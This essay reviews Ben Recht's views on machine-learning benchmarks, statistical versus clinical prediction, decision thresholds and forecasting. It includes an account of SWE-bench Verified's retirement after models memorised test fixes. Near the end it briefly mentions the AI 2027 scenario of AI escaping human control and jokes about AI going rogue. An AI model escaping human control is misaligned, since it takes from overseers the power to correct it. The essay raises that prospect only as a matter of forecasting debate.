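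A journal published the essay with sixteen discussions, which *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024) lists. In his, *The Mechanics of Frictionless Reproducibility*, Recht bases his explanation on distributed optimization, in which many computers search for the lowest value of one function and share what they find. Research groups correspond to the computers, and the error on the benchmark corresponds to the function. A group doesn't need to know why a change helped, as long as others can confirm that it did and start from there. The analogy also suggests why models resemble each other, since people who start from the same published code will tend to end up with similar models.

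Recht thinks that this process has driven machine learning more than theory has. His complaints about generalization theory support the claim that theory mattered less, because a guarantee that is empty for large networks can't have guided anyone in building them. The evidence that benchmarks mattered more is mainly historical. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how a 1987 speech benchmark from the US defense research agency DARPA showed that the most advanced AI of the day could not outperform "dumb" statistical methods, which helped to bring on years of low funding. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet by a wide margin, and the field changed direction. Benchmarks clearly settled arguments in both cases, and Hardt, whom the magazine interviewed, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". But computers became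 much faster and datasets much larger over the same decades, and there is no comparable field without benchmarks to compare against, so it is hard to say how much of the progress benchmarks caused.

Other discussants were more reserved about Donoho's account. Lorena Barba, for example, titled her reply *The Path to Frictionless Reproducibility Is Still Under Construction*.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

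Recht trusts test sets only for comparing models. In the 2023 post that *train test split* quotes, he wrote that performance on new data "is not predictable from benchmarking". *train test split* argues that this goes too far, because companies that regularly add recent cases to their test sets often get good estimates, at least when conditions change slowly. The ImageNet results fit both views. Accuracy on the old test set predicted accuracy on the new one very well, but only after somebody had built the new set and worked out the formula. Before that, a company that relied on a reported 83% would have overestimated accuracy by eleven points, even on pictures from the same website.

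Such drops also cast doubt on claims that image models have reached human level, as Recht and colleagues pointed out. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, accept that benchmarks are useful but deny that any finite dataset can measure something as vague as "visual understanding" or "language understanding". Their related objection concerns construct validity, or whether a test measures what people say it measures, so it would apply even if every score were perfectly accurate.

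In *Predictive Models Are Never Clean*, Recht raises a similar worry about forecasting. He objects to a "logical inversion" in which people take accurate predictions as a sign that the forecaster understands the subject, and read the forecaster's reasoning only if the score is good enough.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public Python projects, and for a time it was a standard measure of how well AI models write software. A model receives a bug description and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its change satisfies tests it never sees. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after experts had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and removed the defective ones. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

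One reason was that many of the tests were still bad. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for bug fixes that the description left out. The faulty problems made up about 16% of the benchmark, so if all of them were impossible, a model that had never seen the solutions could score at most about 84%. The record was already 80.9%.

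The other reason was that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used another model to probe GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. All three could reproduce original fixes or details of the problem descriptions word for word. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

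Neither fault is adaptive overfitting in the sense of the paradox, where the answers stay hidden and researchers learn only from scores. A score on 500 problems can take 501 values, so it reveals less than nine bits of information, whereas a model that trained on the fix may have the whole answer. Recht and colleagues count training on the test set as the extreme form of an adaptivity gap, but a ladder or a limit on submissions would not have prevented it here. The bad tests were unrelated to reuse, since they would have scored even the first model incorrectly.

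The reassuring evidence about rankings therefore doesn't apply here. Companies train on different data, so one model may have seen more of the solutions than another. OpenAI found signs that models do better on problems they have seen.

Recht could fairly answer that an ingredient was missing, because everyone knew what was in ImageNet's training set. Seven months earlier, in *Metascience of pull requests*, he had warned that researchers can learn only so much even from a model with public weights when they have no idea what it was trained on. But openness also contributed to the trouble, since the problems and their fixes were public and so got into the training data. OpenAI now recommends writing tests privately and password-protecting any that are posted online. These measures protect the test set by giving up some of the sharing that Recht credits for the field's progress.

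## From predictions to decisions

A hospital that knows a patient's chance of coming back still has to decide whether a nurse should call. Suppose the patient will return with probability *p*. Calling someone who would have stayed well is a false alarm and costs C_false. Failing to call someone who does return is a miss and costs C_miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, calling has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)C_false and not calling has an expected cost of *p*C_miss, so the nurse should call when

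*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

With costs of 1 and 9, the threshold is 0.1. For a thousand patients who each have a 15% chance of returning, calling everyone costs about 850 and calling nobody costs about 1,350. The threshold in the earlier example with the fivefold penalty was 5/6, so 0 was the best guess.

In Lecture 3 of his fall 2026 forecasting seminar, Recht taught how to use past rates to find the best response under a given score. He wrote that he puts "some variant of this lecture in every class I teach". He also gave a talk on the subject in New York on October 31, 2025, during that year's course. According to NYU's *CDS Colloquium* (2025), the talk covered predictions about individuals and the experiments that governments use to set rules for everyone.

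The probability can also come from a test result. In *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics*, Recht (2025) sketches a policy that uses the prevalence of a disease, the accuracy of the test and the costs of each mistake to decide who should get a drug. Suppose the test catches 90% of the sick and clears 90% of the healthy. If 2% of people have the disease, someone who tests positive has it with probability 0.018/(0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%, and should get the drug at the costs above. If only 1% have it, the probability is about 8%, and someone who tests positive should not get the drug.

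### What a user of the rule has to assume

Someone has to choose the losses, because they can't be determined from the patients' records. If the loss for a miss is 4 instead of 9, the threshold rises to 0.2 and the patients with a 15% risk don't get a call. A patient and an insurer could easily disagree about how large that loss should be.

The list of actions also has to be fixed in advance. The calculation compares calling with not calling, so it can't produce another option, such as a home visit. In *Qualitative Forecasts*, Recht (2026) discusses the psychologist Gary Klein, who followed firefighters, doctors and chess players and found that they match a situation to past experience and imagine how it might unfold. Recht spent six months trying to build machine learning systems that could do the same, and gave up. He now thinks that people have to imagine what could happen before they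 can estimate how likely it is.

The rule also ignores any effect the action has on the outcome. Suppose a call costs 1, a return costs 9, and a call lowers one patient's risk from 60% to 58% and another's from 25% to 5%. The call saves 0.18 in expected costs for the first patient and 1.8 for the second, so only the second is worth calling, even though the first is far more likely to return. The hospital needs to know how a call changes the risk, which it can't learn from a prediction of who will return. The usual way to find out is to call some patients at random.

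### Meehl's case for the formula

People were arguing about who should estimate such probabilities before the term "machine learning" existed. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), based on lectures from 1947, Paul Meehl compared professionals' judgment with statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule turns recorded data into a prediction. Typical questions were whether a prisoner would reoffend if released, or whether a depressed patient would attempt suicide if not hospitalized. Meehl concluded that the statistical method would never do worse than the professionals.

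Many psychologists rejected the whole comparison. Gordon Allport had argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, concluding that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending is a "fatal non-sequitur". The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered a similar complaint from doctors by pointing out that if every patient were unique, clinicians couldn't learn from their past patients either. Recht places Meehl between Allport and Hill, but closer to Hill.

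The earliest study Meehl found was by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who in 1928 scored a thousand Illinois parole cases on 21 factors, such as age, type of offense and work history. Burgess gave each factor a 0 or a 1 and added them up. Of the 68 men with at least sixteen favorable factors, one reoffended; of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. Burgess then set a cutoff of ten factors and compared the result with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists:

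| Who predicted | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's count | 86% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could also call a case uncertain, while the count gave a prediction for every man. But Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* describes the exercise as "postdiction", meaning that Burgess scored the rule on cases whose outcomes were already known. If he also used those cases to choose the factors or the cutoff, the rule had an advantage that the psychiatrists lacked.

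Later evidence doesn't depend on Burgess. Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 comparisons in 2000. Recht reports that mechanical rules were clearly better in 46% of them, the two methods were within about five percentage points in 48%, and clinicians were clearly better in under 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 48 comparisons in 2006, and the shares, in the same order, were 52%, 38% and 10%. Saying that mechanical rules are "never worse" is therefore a little too strong, although with this many comparisons clinicians would win some by luck.

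### Why Recht calls the game rigged

Recht accepts this evidence, but thinks the design of the comparison nearly guarantees the result. Whoever sets it up limits the possible outcomes to a short list, such as "reoffends" and "does not reoffend". The clinician and the formula get the same machine-readable data and are judged only by their average score over many cases.

This is another case of metrical determinism, in which the outcome rates and the scoring rule fix the best prediction for each group of identical records. A clinician can match that prediction but can't improve on it. *A statistic is as a statistic does* (2025), a response on the blog Surfing Complexity, describes Recht as accusing Meehl of cheating by framing diagnosis as a statistical problem.

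Meehl had anticipated part of this with an example about a Professor Glotz, who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. A clinician would notice the broken leg, which a table of past Fridays would not include. Meehl's answer was to keep score of such exceptions too, which is why he closed with the line "always the actuary will have the final word". If a clinician overrides the table on ten Fridays, and both kinds of error count equally, the overrides help only if Glotz stays home on more than five of those Fridays.

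Recht also worries that, outside the contest, professionals who defer to software all day may lose their expertise, tire of the constant decisions or stop paying attention. He thinks a family doctor or a trial judge often considers benefits that no score includes, and that the person affected cares more about the effect on their own life than about the average. Recht still finds Meehl's conditions useful because clinicians can use them to see where a formula is likely to help, which is with clear multiple-choice questions about simple actions. Meehl never wanted to do away with clinicians and thought they were needed for open-ended questions.

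### A defense of the formula

Recht's mathematics explains less of Meehl's evidence than the word "rigged" suggests. He shows that the best possible rule, computed after all the outcomes are known, can't lose. Burgess's rule just added up 21 equally weighted factors, so the psychiatrists had plenty of room to beat it, but they didn't. No choice of scoring rule guarantees that crude rules built on old cases will do so well on new ones, so their success is a finding about clinicians.

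In his notes *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared*, Cosma Shalizi considers the explanation that clinicians may be about as accurate as anyone can be with limited time and information and a brain badly suited to arithmetic. The difficulty, he adds, is that clinicians seem to do as well as the formulas in some areas.

A defender of statistical rules can also question Recht's contrast between the individual and the average. If a rule makes five fewer mistakes per hundred patients, five individuals are better off, even if nobody can name them beforehand. Leaving decisions to people's discretion also harms some individuals. Burgess hoped his count would make parole more liberal and less political by taking some power away from biased judges.

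This defense is convincing when the recorded outcome is what people care about. It is weaker for an outcome such as return to the hospital within thirty days, since a patient may come back because a nurse rightly told them to. A clinician who ignores the score could then be serving the patient better, but that decision would count as a mistake in the average.

### Rules that people agree on beforehand

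In *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics*, Recht is much more favorable to fixed rules. He argues that the main practical use of statistical tests is regulation, and introduces the term "ex ante policy" for rules people set before collecting data to determine what they will do afterwards. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, usually expects two randomized trials with significant results before it approves a drug.

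In Recht's one-line version of such a test, a regulator approves the treatment if the correlation between receiving it and doing well is at least *t*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of patients and *t* is usually 1.96. With 400 patients, half of them treated, the threshold is 0.098. The treatment passes if 110 treated and 90 untreated patients recover, which gives a correlation of 0.10, but fails if the counts are 109 and 91, which gives 0.09. A useless treatment would pass about one trial in forty, or about one time in 1,600 if it had to pass two trials.

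Recht regards 1.96 as a convention that "might as well be 2". Nobody derived it from the harm of approving a useless drug or rejecting a good one. He values the rule because companies, doctors and patients can see it in advance, argue about it and change it. He distinguishes setting such a rule from working out after the fact whether a theory is true, for which he thinks no reliable formula exists.

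The two papers are in tension, because a transparent rule that stops a drug company from distorting the evidence also stops a doctor from making an exception. They are easier to reconcile if we consider whom a rule constrains, since Recht wants rules for parties with something to sell and discretion for professionals who know the person their decision affects. But professionals also have interests and prejudices, so he needs to defend this distinction more than he does.

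### Forecasts without understanding

In fall 2026, Recht built the seminar "Forecasting: A Critical Retrospective" around the question of why people want numerical forecasts at all. The class studied weather, earthquakes, economies, epidemics and elections, then turned to the culture of forecasting. In *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers*, Recht (2026) returns to the idea that accurate forecasts are a sign of understanding and writes that "you can mathematically prove" it false. The proof uses defensive forecasting, the name Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer gave to methods that choose each forecast to correct for past errors.

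For example, suppose a forecaster gives a 0.5 chance of rain on the first day and then repeats the previous day's weather, with 1 for rain and 0 for dry. If we add up the outcome minus the forecast for each day, each forecast cancels the outcome before it, so the total is always +0.5 or −0.5. After a thousand days, the average forecast is within 0.0005 of the actual frequency of rain, whatever the weather did. If rain were a fair coin flip, a forecaster who knew this and said 0.5 every day would typically have a total about 16 away from zero.

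Stricter tests need more totals. A judge might require rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, in both summer and winter. The forecaster keeps a running total of errors for each requirement and picks a forecast so that neither rain nor dry weather can push the totals further in the direction they already lean. Such a forecast exists if the lean varies smoothly with the forecast. If the lean is zero at some forecast, that forecast is safe. Otherwise, the lean has the same sign at every forecast, and either 0 or 1 is safe. As in the perceptron proof, the squared length of the list of totals then grows by at most a fixed amount each day, so the average errors shrink at least as fast as 1/√*n*, the rate we would expect if the outcomes had been drawn with the stated probabilities.

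This proves that passing such a test is poor evidence of understanding, but Recht goes too far when he writes that such metrics can be "maximized" without a model of the world. Suppose rainy and dry days alternate. A forecaster who repeats yesterday's weather is as wrong as possible every day after the first, but still gets the average right. Anyone who noticed the pattern would score perfectly. A mechanical forecaster could exploit the pattern too, but only if someone had included yesterday's weather in the tests. In general, these methods guarantee a score about as good as that of the best rule in some chosen set, so knowledge still helps in choosing the set. They also require feedback on outcomes along the way, which a forecaster of a single distant event doesn't get.

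Recht's example of a forecasting success fits this reading. *Cool's Moving Out and Moving In* (Recht, 2026) describes how weather forecasting turned to physics in the twentieth century, after Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed measuring the state of the atmosphere and calculating what it would do next.

Recht also argues that the standard advice for human forecasters is mostly bookkeeping: find similar past events, calculate how often they turned out a given way, then adjust. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, which supports Recht's view that a machine can do the job. The first open problem Alexander lists is conditional forecasting, such as estimating how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Decision-makers need these forecasts because they want to know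 what will follow if they act.

### What forecasts are for

When the seminar ended, Recht wrote that making a forecast requires a story about what you believe, what could happen and "what you value in such imagined futures". His students had to do this for projects on air quality, gut health and rain delays in cricket. For Recht, values enter through their choices of what to record and how to score it. Some unreliable numbers are still useful. For example, nobody can say when an earthquake will strike, but estimates of how often earthquakes happen inform building rules.

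His most pointed example is the Imperial College report of March 2020 on COVID-19. In *Into the Waves*, Recht (2026) recounts that Neil Ferguson and colleagues estimated 510,000 deaths in the UK if the government did nothing, 250,000 under milder measures and 20,000 under a strict shutdown. Their simulation had over 900 parameters, almost all of them unknown, and the report gave no error bars. They nevertheless called suppression "the only viable strategy at the current time". Recht considers the report more advocacy than science.

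That judgment is fair to the report's conclusion but too harsh on the forecasts. They were conditional forecasts, and a government needs some form of these to choose between policies. Many governments then closed schools and businesses, so nobody could observe what would have happened if they had done nothing. Judging the forecast of 510,000 deaths by how many people died would repeat the mistake of judging a nurse's call by whether the patient came back.

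### Recht on forecasts about AI

Recht announced the seminar in August 2026 with a joke about AI. He wrote that popular forecasts suggested AIs would "be able to do everything taught in a CS degree by late 2026" and go rogue by the following spring. He wondered why he should prepare a probability course when he could be at the gym getting ready for "robot enslavement in the salt mines".

A forecast that AI would master a whole degree by late 2026 may have been too fast, but most forecasters had underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against eighteen months of progress and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it the most. AI experts had underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but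 allowing six to eighteen months for what they promised in six would have produced good forecasts.

In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) argues that the companies' predictions come true because they describe what engineers and executives want to build, and companies with trillions of dollars can make much of it happen. He calls scenarios like *AI 2027*, a widely read account of AI escaping human control, "design documents, not forecasts". *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) offers some support. In an earlier set of predictions by one of the people behind *AI 2027*, the technical claims held up, but most of those about politics and culture, which AI companies control much less, did not.

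But a plan backed by that much money is also good evidence of what will happen, so calling a scenario a design document gives no reason to expect it to fail. Ridicule also doesn't settle whether to prepare for the worst scenarios. If a miss were 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting would be a probability of one in a thousand. Recht's more serious objection is about who decides how bad each error is. He follows the scholar Sheila Jasanoff, who argues that when experts turn a political choice into a calculation, they shut out the people who will live with the result.
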